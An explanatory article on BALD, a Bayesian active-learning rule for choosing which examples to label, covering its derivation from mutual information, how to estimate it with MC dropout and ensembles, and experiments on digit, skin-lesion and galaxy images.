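# BALD and Epistemic Uncertainty: Choosing Which Data to Label for Image and Language Models

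## Labelling data in rounds

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) is a method for choosing which examples people should label next when training a machine-learning model. A label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as the digit in an image of handwriting or the topic of a news story. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) named the method in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* and applied it to Gaussian process classifiers, a family of statistical models. Researchers later applied it to neural networks that classify images, and then to language models. BALD is a form of active learning, which rests on the hypothesis that a model needs less training data if it can choose the data itself.

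Choosing which data to label is useful because labels can be expensive or slow to produce. Some are free, because people mark spam and rate films for their own purposes. But in speech recognition, Settles (2010) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, labelling one minute of audio can take ten minutes for words and nearly seven hours for phonemes (the separate speech sounds). Marking gene and disease names in biomedical text usually takes a biologist with a doctorate. The unlabelled recordings and articles are often plentiful.

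### The loop

Annotators label a small starting set, and a first model is trained on it. The examples still unlabelled form the pool. A rule called an acquisition function scores each pool example by how useful its label would be, and annotators label the examples with the top scores. Those examples move from the pool to the training set, and the model is trained again on the larger set. This process repeats until the model is accurate enough or the labelling budget runs out.

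A learning algorithm can also generate its own inputs for people to label, instead of drawing them from a pool. Settles recounts that when Lang and Baum tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, their annotators saw artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol in them. Drawing from a pool of real data avoids this problem.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) ran the loop on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images, balanced across the ten digits, and set aside 100 more for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The remaining images, nearly 60,000, made up the pool. They added the 10 highest-scoring images to the training set in each of 100 rounds, or 1,000 in total. MNIST is already labelled, so they simulated annotation by hiding each pool image's label until the rule picked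 that image. Researchers usually test selection rules this way.

The ten images of one round are a batch. Retraining after every label would let each choice draw on all the earlier labels, but Gal and colleagues would have needed 1,000 training runs instead of 100. Settles gives two reasons for working in batches: training can be slow, and annotators work in parallel. If five people are labelling and the rule releases one example at a time, four of them are idle. The drawback of batches is that the rule must choose the whole batch before any of its labels arrive, so the chosen examples may contain overlapping information.

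An acquisition function has to beat the simplest alternative, which is picking examples at random. Settles compares uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples where the current model's predictions are least certain, with random choice on a toy problem of 400 points from two classes. A simple classifier reached 90% accuracy when trained on 30 points from uncertainty sampling and 70% when trained on 30 random points. The advantage was smaller on the real task of telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. With 30 labels, uncertainty sampling gave 81% accuracy and random choice gave 73%.

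Uncertainty sampling is the obvious rule for choosing which data to label, and BALD is easiest to understand as a correction to it. To see what it corrects, we first need a way to measure uncertainty.

### Entropy, posterior and mutual information

The usual measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

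A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0. For a prediction over ten digits, the sum has ten terms instead of two, and the entropy is at most $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which changes the unit (a fair coin then has about 0.69 nats) but not the ranking of examples.

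So far the coin is known and only the toss is uncertain. Suppose instead that a drawer holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides, and someone takes out a coin without looking. Before any toss, the chance that it is the two-headed coin is 1/2. The coin is then tossed and lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it is the two-headed coin rises to 2/3. The updated distribution, 2/3 for the two-headed coin and 1/3 for the fair one, is called the posterior.

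For a neural network, the unknowns are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The posterior spreads probability over their possible settings according to how plausible each setting was beforehand and how well it fits the labels seen so far. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network of any reasonable size, so methods work with posterior samples, each a plausible model drawn from the posterior or an approximation to it. In the coin example, a posterior sample is a single guess at which coin it is, and two guesses in three will be "two-headed".

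Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity should reduce, on average, the entropy of another. Before the first toss, the entropy over the two coins is 1 bit. Heads has a probability of 3/4 and leaves the posterior of 2/3 and 1/3, whose entropy is 0.92 bits. Tails has a probability of 1/4 and identifies the coin, leaving an entropy of 0. The average entropy after the toss is 0.69 bits, so the toss provides about 0.31 bits of information about which coin was drawn.

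Most of that 0.31 comes from tails, the unlikely result, because it gives the whole answer, while heads barely helps. Mutual information is an expectation, so a particular outcome can provide less information than that.

BALD scores each pool example using the same quantity, with the model's parameters in place of the coin and the example's unknown label in place of the toss.

### Two images, one prediction

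Suppose a digit classifier gives two pool images the same prediction, 50% for a 1 and 50% for a 7. The first image is a smudge that could be either. The second is clear, but the writer drew the 1 with a long upstroke, as many Europeans do, and every 1 in the training set so far is a plain vertical line. The predictive entropy, meaning the entropy of the prediction after averaging over posterior samples, is 1 bit for both images, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally.

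The individual posterior samples distinguish the two images. Every plausible model gives roughly 50/50 on the smudge, but on the crisp digit about half are confident in a 1 and the other half in a 7. Labelling the crisp digit shows which half is wrong, and what the model learns also applies to every other 1 in that style. The smudge's label favours no model over any other, and a second annotator might well have given the opposite answer.

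The smudge has aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the label itself. The crisp digit has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) describe these, roughly, as the irreducible and reducible parts of the total uncertainty. They conjecture that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to how useful an example is in active learning.

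Kirsch (2024) gives a more practical test in *Advancing Deep Active Learning & Data Subset Selection*. Epistemic uncertainty at an input is high when the model has not seen that input before, and it falls once the input joins the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty does not fall with more data. The measured amount can even rise, because the first few labels may happen to agree on an image that people would dispute. Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only in the sense that more labels will not reduce it; a better scan of a smudged image might. Kirsch therefore recommends that a system defer to an expert when epistemic uncertainty is high, and return to the data source for a better measurement when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

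In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with digits like the smudge. Their dataset, Dirty-MNIST, adds ambiguous digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary ones. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains how to make such a digit. A generative network encodes two real digits as short lists of numbers, then decodes a list partway between them into an image that resembles both. For the labelling test, Mukhoti and colleagues filled the pool with 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, started from 20 clean labelled images and added five per round until the training set reached 300.

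Choosing images by the entropy of a single network's prediction gave a peak accuracy of 50%, while choosing them by the paper's own epistemic score gave 70% with 240 labels. This score measures how densely the training images occupy the region of the network's internal features where a new image falls. A low density indicates that the image is unfamiliar. The score is not BALD, but the experiment also tested BALD's quantity, mutual information, using three separately trained networks. This method also clearly beat the remaining baselines.

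A pool with sixty ambiguous images for every clean one is close to the worst case for plain entropy. On ordinary MNIST the difference was much smaller. The same three networks needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy. The benefit of mutual information therefore seems to depend heavily on how much of the pool is ambiguous, and it may be small for a carefully cleaned dataset.

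*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) repeated the test with the same sixty-to-one mix and found the same effect. Four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty ended at similar accuracy, so on this pool, at least, leaving out the aleatoric part mattered more than the choice of epistemic score. According to *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), Dirty-MNIST has become the main standard for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their parameters. That evaluation uses pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar input.

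### Where the idea comes from

The idea of scoring a question by how much information its answer is expected to provide predates its use with neural networks. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Shannon's entropy to experimental design, measuring how much information an experiment provides about unknown parameters, given a prior distribution over them. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. In active learning, the experiment is asking someone for a label.

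MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, brought this way of thinking to machine learning and scored candidate measurements by how informative he expected them to be. He derived a different criterion for each of three things one might want information about. BALD measures information about the model's parameters. MacKay thought the main weakness of all three criteria might be their assumption that the hypothesis space is correct. If no setting of the parameters describes the data well, a candidate can score highly because its label would narrow down the choice among models that are all wrong.

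Houlsby and colleagues aim to reduce uncertainty about the parameters as fast as possible. Finding the best whole set of examples to label is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They instead use a greedy method, which picks the single most informative example now and then searches again, so it suits labelling in rounds. They seek information about the parameters, even though the real goal is usually a model that predicts well, because expected performance is often hard to calculate and the people training the model may not know in advance which inputs it will receive or how serious its mistakes will be.

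To use this idea in a labelling project, we need to know how to compute the mutual information between a label and millions of parameters whose posterior cannot be computed exactly, how to choose a whole batch with a rule built to score one example at a time, and whether the method still works for text. A digit has ten possible labels, but a summary or a translation has no fixed list of right answers, and it is far from obvious that disagreement between models means the same thing there.

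## Computing the BALD score

Mutual information is symmetric, so a label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. Houlsby and colleagues used this symmetry in BALD to replace an entropy over all the model's parameters, which is usually intractable, with an entropy over a few possible labels. The label entropy can be computed in a line of code.

### From parameters to labels

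Write $x$ for a pool example, $y$ for its unknown label, $\theta$ for the parameters, $\mathcal D$ for the labelled data so far and $\mathrm H$ for entropy. The starting point is the amount by which we expect the entropy of the posterior to fall once the label arrives:

$$\mathrm H[\theta\mid\mathcal D]\;-\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)}\big[\mathrm H[\theta\mid y,x,\mathcal D]\big].$$

The first term is our current uncertainty about the parameters, and the second is the uncertainty we expect to remain after labelling. We don't know the label yet, so the second term averages over the possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) calls the fall in entropy for a single outcome the information gain, so the expression above is the expected information gain.

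Calculating the BALD score directly from the entropy of the posterior over parameters takes a great deal of computation. The number of points in a grid over the parameter space grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and estimates of entropy from random samples tend to be biased. For a Gaussian process, which has infinitely many parameters, the expression is not well defined. Earlier methods instead fitted a simpler distribution to the posterior and computed its entropy, but they still had to update the posterior once for each possible label of each candidate. With nearly 60,000 images in the MNIST pool and ten possible digits, scoring the pool once would take nearly 600,000 updates.

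To avoid this, we can split the joint entropy of the parameters and the label in two ways. We can count the parameters first and then the label given the parameters, or the label first and then the parameters given the label:

$$\mathrm H[\theta\mid\mathcal D]+\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]\;=\;\mathrm H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]+\mathbb E_{y}\big[\mathrm H[\theta\mid y,x,\mathcal D]\big].$$

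Two simplifications go into the left-hand side. Looking at an unlabelled example does not change the posterior, so $x$ drops out of the first term. And once we fix the parameters, the old labels add nothing to the prediction, so $\mathcal D$ drops out of the second. Moving one term across from each side gives

$$\mathrm H[\theta\mid\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{y}\big[\mathrm H[\theta\mid y,x,\mathcal D]\big]\;=\;\mathrm H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)}\big[\mathrm H[y\mid x,\theta]\big].$$

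The left side is the expected reduction in posterior entropy described earlier, and the right side is the BALD score. Both equal the mutual information $\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D]$.

We can check this with the two coins in the drawer. Working through the posteriors after heads and after tails gave 0.31 bits. The other calculation uses only the toss probabilities, so it doesn't need a posterior for each possible outcome. Heads has a probability of 3/4, so the entropy of the toss is 0.81 bits. If we knew which coin we had, the entropy would be 1 bit for the fair one and 0 for the two-headed one, or 0.5 on average. The difference is again 0.31 bits.

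The same saving applies to a classifier. Both entropies on the right are sums over the possible labels, so each has ten terms for a digit and two for a yes-or-no question, however many parameters the model has. The score uses only the current posterior, so one update after each round of labelling is enough to score the whole pool.

The method's name refers to disagreement because the right-hand side is large only when individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions of the label.

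### Splitting the predictive entropy

Moving the average entropy to the other side gives a formula for the two kinds of uncertainty in the smudged digit and the crisp one:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D]}_{\text{epistemic term (BALD)}}.$$

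*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the mathematics of BALD to a classical result of information theory, which splits the entropy of any random variable into a conditional entropy and a mutual information. Calling the two parts "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is a debatable interpretation. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), for example, treats BALD as only an estimate of what the model would learn from further data.

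Neither term on the right can be negative, so BALD is never larger than the predictive entropy. An example whose averaged prediction is confident therefore cannot score highly, but high predictive entropy doesn't guarantee a high BALD score.

### Estimating the score from samples

For a neural network, the averages over $\theta$ have no exact solution, so Gal and colleagues replace them with averages over $T$ posterior samples. Dropout or an ensemble of networks can supply the samples. The calculation then goes as follows:

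1. Draw $T$ posterior samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, and use the same ones for the whole pool.
2. For a pool example $x$, compute the probability $p_t(c)$ that sample $t$ gives to each label $c$.
3. Average over the samples to get $\bar p(c)=\frac1T\sum_t p_t(c)$.
4. Compute the entropy of $\bar p$. This is the predictive entropy.
5. Compute the entropy of each $p_t$ separately and average the results. This is the aleatoric term.
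6. Subtract the aleatoric term from the predictive entropy.

In one line,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{BALD}}(x)=-\sum_c \bar p(c)\log_2\bar p(c)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_c p_t(c)\log_2 p_t(c).$$

Steps 4 and 5 use the same numbers and differ only in whether we average before or after taking the entropy. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the procedure works with any type of model as long as it is Bayesian, meaning that it has a posterior to draw from.

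Suppose there are two labels, four posterior samples, and three pool examples. The second column gives the probability of a positive label under each posterior sample, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Example | Four samples | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric term | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
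| C | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

A is the smudge and B is the crisp digit. Predictive entropy ranks them equally, but BALD gives B nearly the maximum score for a binary label and gives A zero. In C, the samples all favor the same class and differ only in how strongly, so its label would provide little evidence about which sample is right. BALD still ranks C above A, whereas predictive entropy ranks C last.

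Four samples are enough for an illustration but not for a reliable score. With only one sample, the average equals the sample and every score is 0, so one ordinary network cannot provide a BALD score. With $T$ samples, the estimate can never exceed $\log_2 T$ bits, so using few samples limits the score for a ten-way disagreement.

Small samples also tend to give scores that are too low. Suppose half the posterior predicts 0.99 and the other half 0.01, as in B, and we draw only two samples. Half the time the two predictions are the same and the score is 0. Otherwise it is 0.92, the true value, so the average is 0.46.

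*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that when the list of possible labels is fixed, the mean squared error of an estimator with the same form as the one above falls at the usual Monte Carlo rate of $1/T$, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives this version for BALD, along with a general-purpose one that draws random labels from the model and runs a second round of sampling for each. The general-purpose version needs far more computation for the same accuracy, but the first version works only if we can list every label and sum over the list.

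The list of labels can also cover every possible value of a count. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) scored images of galaxies whose shapes volunteers had to describe by answering questions. Each label is a vote count, such as how many of about 40 volunteers called the galaxy smooth. The network predicts the probability that a typical volunteer gives that answer, and the binomial distribution turns this into a probability for every count from 0 to 40. The six steps apply with these 41 labels. The number of volunteers who would answer a question was unknown in advance, so Walmsley and colleagues used the average for that question.

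The score depends heavily on what we treat as one label. Suppose two equally plausible networks predict different shares of volunteers who will say "smooth", 40% for one and 60% for the other. A single vote provides about 0.03 bits of information about which network is right. Forty votes provide more than half a bit, because counts near 16 are fairly easy to tell apart from counts near 24.

### The Gaussian process form

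Houlsby and colleagues could compute the score without sampling for their own model, a Gaussian process classifier. In this model the unknown is a function $f$, and the label of $x$ is positive with probability $\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Standard fitting methods approximate the posterior of $f(x)$ at each candidate $x$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The predictive entropy then has an exact formula, but the aleatoric term requires an integral that has no exact formula.

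They noticed that the entropy $h(\Phi(f))$, plotted against $f$, is almost exactly a bell curve, $\exp(-f^2/(\pi\ln 2))$. Substituting the bell curve makes the integral easy, and the score becomes

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right)-\frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right),\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04.$$

Here $h$ has to be in bits so that both terms have the same units. When $\mu=0$, the averaged prediction is 50/50 and predictive entropy is 1 bit, whatever the variance. The BALD score, however, is 0 when $\sigma^2=0$, about 0.28 when $\sigma^2=1$ and about 0.69 when $\sigma^2=10$. A small variance corresponds to example A and a large one to example B. The formula is also smooth in $x$ for most common models, so when there is no fixed pool, you can use gradient search to look for the most informative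 input.

The bell curve is off by at most about 0.0027 bits. The error is largest when $\mu$ is near $\pm2.05$ and the variance is close to zero. The true score there is 0 and the formula gives a slightly negative value, which hardly matters because nobody would choose that example to label.

A worse approximation comes earlier, when a normal distribution replaces the true posterior. Houlsby and colleagues measured the effect of both approximations on a cancer dataset, using long sampling runs as the reference. They took the example that each approximation ranked first and calculated how much less information it offered than the best one available. The bell curve alone lost 0.16%. Expectation propagation, which fits the normal distribution by adjusting it to match one label at a time, lost about 7.5%. The Laplace approximation, which centres it on the most probable function, lost about 42%.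 These results come from one dataset, but it is plausible that on many others, too, a poor posterior can ruin the choice of example even when the score is calculated almost without error.

### Comparison with other rules

The 2011 experiments compared BALD with random selection and several established rules on three artificial, eight public classification and three preference datasets. The most informative comparison is with maximum entropy sampling, which uses the predictive entropy without subtracting the aleatoric term.

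Dropping the aleatoric term is sometimes justified. *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Sebastiani and Wynn, 2000) showed that, under suitable conditions, choosing the observations with the highest entropy also minimizes the expected entropy of the parameters. The standard case is regression with the same measurement noise everywhere, where the aleatoric term is the same for every candidate and subtracting it does not change the ranking. In classification, the noise varies from one input to the next, so the equivalence fails.

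Maximum entropy sampling did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the two classes. On an artificial checkerboard without noise, it is equivalent to BALD. It also did about as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, and Houlsby and colleagues conclude from this that those datasets contain little noise. This is consistent with the modest gap between the two rules that Mukhoti and colleagues later found on ordinary MNIST.

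Query by committee is more similar to BALD. It draws several plausible models, has each one vote for a label, and picks the example with the most even vote. But voting discards each model's confidence. If the four samples in the table had predicted 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, the vote would be split two against two, as it is for B, but the BALD score would be only about 0.0003 bits. Query by committee also did poorly on the noisy block, though elsewhere it was often only slightly worse.

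In *Fast Sparse Gaussian Process Methods*, Lawrence, Seeger and Herbrich designed the informative vector machine to train a Gaussian process on a small part of a labelled dataset, because the computation needed to train on all of it grows with the cube of its size. The method repeatedly adds the point whose known label most reduces the posterior entropy. They point out that in active learning the label is still unknown, so a selection rule would need to use the expected reduction instead.

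In the comparison, the informative vector machine did well on the checkerboard and very badly on the noisy block, where it mostly chose points from one class, making the entropy fall quickly but artificially. It also did worse than BALD on some real datasets with little noise, and Houlsby and colleagues suspect that its approximations are the cause. It has to recompute an approximate posterior for every candidate, so it relies on a fast, rough update method. BALD updates the posterior only once per round, so it can use a slower, more accurate method.

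The classification experiments measured how many more labels each rule needed than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance of a model trained on the whole pool. Every other rule needed more on average, so BALD's advantage was consistent, but against good competitors it was often small. The closest was a method by Zhu and colleagues that tries to minimise future errors directly. It needed a median of 1.4 extra labels, and the middle half of its results included a tie with BALD. That method requires much more computation and, unlike BALD, sees the test inputs in advance.

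BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few labels. Houlsby and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfit when it had little data because they kept its hyperparameters fixed. These settings control properties such as how quickly $f$ can vary. For practical use, they recommend choosing the first few examples at random and tuning the hyperparameters as labels arrive.

### Nuisance parameters and preferences

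Sometimes only part of the model is of interest. Houlsby and colleagues divide the parameters into those we want to learn, $\theta^+$, and nuisance parameters, $\theta^-$, and change the second term of the score so that it averages over the nuisance parameters before taking the entropy:

$$\mathrm H\big[\mathbb E_{\theta^+,\theta^-}\,p(y\mid x,\theta^+,\theta^-)\big]-\mathbb E_{\theta^+}\Big[\mathrm H\big[\mathbb E_{\theta^-\mid\theta^+}\,p(y\mid x,\theta^+,\theta^-)\big]\Big].$$

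In Example B, suppose $\theta^+$ has two possible values, with two of the four samples belonging to each. If both samples for one value give 0.99 and both samples for the other give 0.01, the score stays at 0.92 bits. If each value has one sample at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the average for each value is 0.5 and the score drops to 0. The samples disagree just as strongly in this second case, but only about $\theta^-$, which we do not want to learn. Hyperparameters are a natural choice for $\theta^-$, although the roles can be reversed when the hyperparameters show which input features matter.

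The method also extends to preferences, where the label records which of two items $u$ and $v$ a person likes better. People give labels of this kind when they compare two replies from a language model. Suppose a hidden function $f$ measures how much the person likes each item. With suitably scaled noise, the probability that they prefer $u$ is $\Phi(f(u)-f(v))$. Only the difference matters, so we can define $g(u,v)=f(u)-f(v)$ and treat each pair as a single input to a binary classifier. If $f$ is a Gaussian process with covariance function $k$, which describes how closely its values at two items are related, then $g$ is one too, with covariance

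$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big)=k(u,u')+k(v,v')-k(u,v')-k(v,u').$$

Swapping the items in a pair flips the sign of $g$, so the probabilities of preferring $u$ and preferring $v$ add up to 1. The closed-form score then applies without further changes. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) later used the same score to choose which pairs to show a decision-maker, but estimated it by sampling instead of using the closed form.

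Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tested BALD on preferences from up to 1,000 users at a time in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*. They used three models and five datasets, including film ratings and sushi preferences, and had BALD, maximum entropy sampling and random choice each select ten comparisons per user. BALD had a lower error than random choice in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. It was significantly better than maximum entropy sampling in nine and significantly worse in two. The largest difference between BALD and maximum entropy sampling was on data from the 2010 UK general election, with a model that used information about the users, where BALD's error was 20.2% and maximum entropy sampling's was 15.8%.

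## Getting plausible models from a deep network

Ordinary training produces one network, and with only one posterior sample, every BALD score is zero. For image classifiers, researchers usually get more samples from MC dropout, a deep ensemble or a Laplace approximation of the network's last layer. These methods only approximate the posterior, and a poor approximation can make BALD select the wrong examples, as it did with Gaussian processes.

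### MC dropout

Dropout is a technique for preventing overfitting that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. People normally turn it off after training, but MC dropout keeps it on. Each pass through the network then leaves out different units and gives a somewhat different prediction, and BALD treats these passes as posterior samples. Every sample has the same trained weights, apart from those that dropout sets to zero. To score a batch jointly, each pass has to use the same selection for every image in the batch.

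The argument for treating these passes as posterior samples comes from variational inference. This approach replaces the posterior with the closest distribution $q$ from a simpler family. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\big].$$

By Bayes' rule, minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising

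$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

which no longer contains the posterior. In the family that corresponds to dropout, each weight comes from a mixture of two narrow normal distributions, one centred at zero and the other at a value that training adjusts. The first term is then the usual training loss with dropout switched on, and the second becomes a penalty on large weights. So a network trained with dropout has already been fitted to approximate the posterior, which is the result Gal and colleagues rely on.

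The divergence also shows how MC dropout can fail. The penalty is large if $q$ gives probability to weights that the posterior rules out, but small if $q$ leaves out weights that are plausible under the posterior. When several quite different networks fit the labels equally well, $q$ may concentrate around just one of them.

MC dropout needs only one training run per round. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) uses it because it handles high-dimensional data, needs less computation than other Bayesian networks and is simple to train. *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) also uses it. Scoring nearly 60,000 MNIST images with 100 passes each still takes nearly six million predictions per round, but the passes can share most of that computation if dropout acts only near the end of the network.

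### The first results on images

Gal and colleagues were the first to use BALD with a deep image network. In their MNIST experiment, with 20 starting labels and ten more per round, they compared it with random choice, maximum entropy sampling and two other rules. Variation ratios picks the images where the averaged prediction gives the lowest probability to its top class. Mean standard deviation picks those where the class probabilities vary most from pass to pass. They ran each rule three times, retrained the network from its initial weights in every round, and averaged the number of labels needed to reach a given test error:

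| Rule | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Maximum entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random choice to reach 5% error, but variation ratios did better without trying to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In a version with a larger validation set, BALD's error after 1,000 labels was 1.80%, slightly worse than maximum entropy (1.74%) and variation ratios (1.64%), while random choice gave 4.66%. With only three repetitions, the order of the leading rules may be partly luck. The large advantage over random choice is much more reliable, but it supports choosing uncertain images in general more than it supports BALD.

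Gal and colleagues then repeated the test with a deterministic network, which used dropout in training but gave one fixed prediction per image. The MC dropout versions were more accurate both early on and at the end. Gal and colleagues attribute this to model uncertainty, but there are two reasons for caution. A deterministic network gives every image a BALD score of zero, so the images in its BALD run were effectively chosen arbitrarily. The MC dropout versions also averaged several passes when predicting the test images, so some of the improvement may come from better predictions rather than a better choice of images.

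The type of network mattered at least as much as the rule for choosing images. On a task with only two digits, a convolutional network trained on randomly chosen images beat the kernel method of Zhu and colleagues, which had been BALD's closest competitor in 2011.

The second test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. Gal and colleagues set aside 100 malignant and 100 benign images for testing, started with 100 labelled images and added 100 per round. They fine-tuned VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and took 20 dropout samples. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one.

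BALD raised the AUC faster than random choice and found more malignant lesions in each round. After four rounds, its AUC was higher than that of a network trained on the whole pool. Gal and colleagues suggest this may be because BALD avoided similar images with conflicting labels. Variation ratios, which worked best on MNIST, failed here because it gave every pool image the same score.

The lesion results are encouraging, but they come from a small dataset. Gal and colleagues used two randomly chosen test sets, and the AUC differed greatly between them. They also compared BALD only with random selection, so we can't tell from this experiment whether subtracting the aleatoric term helped.

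### Galaxy Zoo

Walmsley and colleagues tried BALD with MC dropout on a much larger labelling problem. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had taken 14 months to classify about 304,000 galaxies, and newer surveys were producing images at least as fast as people could label them. The researchers simulated active learning with votes that volunteers had already cast. To predict whether a galaxy is smooth, they started with 256 random galaxies and added 128 in each of 20 rounds. For the harder question of whether it has a central bar, they started with 512 and added 256 per round.

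On the smoothness question, BALD reached the same error with 256 new galaxies as random choice did with 640, which is 60% fewer. On the bar question it needed 1,280 instead of 2,048, or 37.5% fewer. These are the largest reductions at any point during training. BALD beat random choice in each of the four runs, but the two reached similar accuracy once they had about 3,000 galaxies for smoothness or 6,000 for bars. Walmsley and colleagues suspect that their fairly small network could not benefit from more data.

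Most galaxies in the catalogue are smooth and have no bar, and BALD chose a more balanced mixture. It also favoured the rarer class of skin lesion. Some of its advantage on both datasets may therefore come from correcting class imbalance, which ordinary MNIST hardly has.

In the same experiment, averaging over MC dropout passes reduced the network's overconfidence but did not eliminate it. For the bar question, predictions from a single pass implied that 92% more galaxies would fall within two percentage points of the predicted vote share than actually did. Averaging reduced this excess to 46%. Each pass also used a differently rotated and cropped copy of the image, so the improvement did not come from dropout alone.

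Walmsley and colleagues set the dropout rate to 0.5 by convention, but they suggest tuning it or training several networks instead of using dropout. A higher rate makes the samples disagree more on average, so the size of a BALD score depends partly on the rate.

### When the samples agree too much

Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that MC dropout suffers from mode collapse. A mode is a peak of the posterior, a group of similar networks that fit the labels well. A deep network's posterior can have many peaks, but the dropout samples are all versions of one trained network and may cover only one peak.

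We can see the effect on BALD with the crisp digit from earlier, where half the plausible models give 0.99 for a 7 and the other half give 0.01. Suppose the dropout samples come only from the first half and give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. The BALD score then drops from 0.92 bits to about 0.003, and the image stays in the pool even though its label would be very informative.

Pop and Fulop repeated the MNIST experiment with 100 dropout passes and found that the chosen images were heavily skewed towards some digits, especially in the first rounds. To check whether this was because those digits were harder, they trained the same type of network on all 60,000 training images and ranked the test images by uncertainty. The over-represented digits were not especially uncertain, and the extra examples did not make them easier to classify.

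They also projected the digits onto a two-dimensional map. The dropout network was often extremely confident in areas of the map that looked like nothing in the training data, where it should have been unsure. This is better evidence of collapse than the skewed digits, because picking the ten highest scores at once can also produce a skewed batch when similar images have similar scores, as they tend to.

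Pop and Fulop's remedy is to train three dropout networks from different random starts and pool the predictions from all their passes. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary ensemble of three networks beat a single dropout network, and three dropout networks did better still. Pop and Fulop note that Beluch and colleagues had also found ensembles more useful than MC dropout for active learning. The remedy relies on each network ending up near a different mode, which different random starts make more likely but do not guarantee.

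### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same labels from different random starts. BALD treats each network as one posterior sample. The networks can differ in all their weights, including those that determine which image features they respond to, so they can disagree in ways that dropout versions of one network cannot. In a comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, cited in *VOLTA* (2026), ensembles separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty better overall than MC dropout and two related methods.

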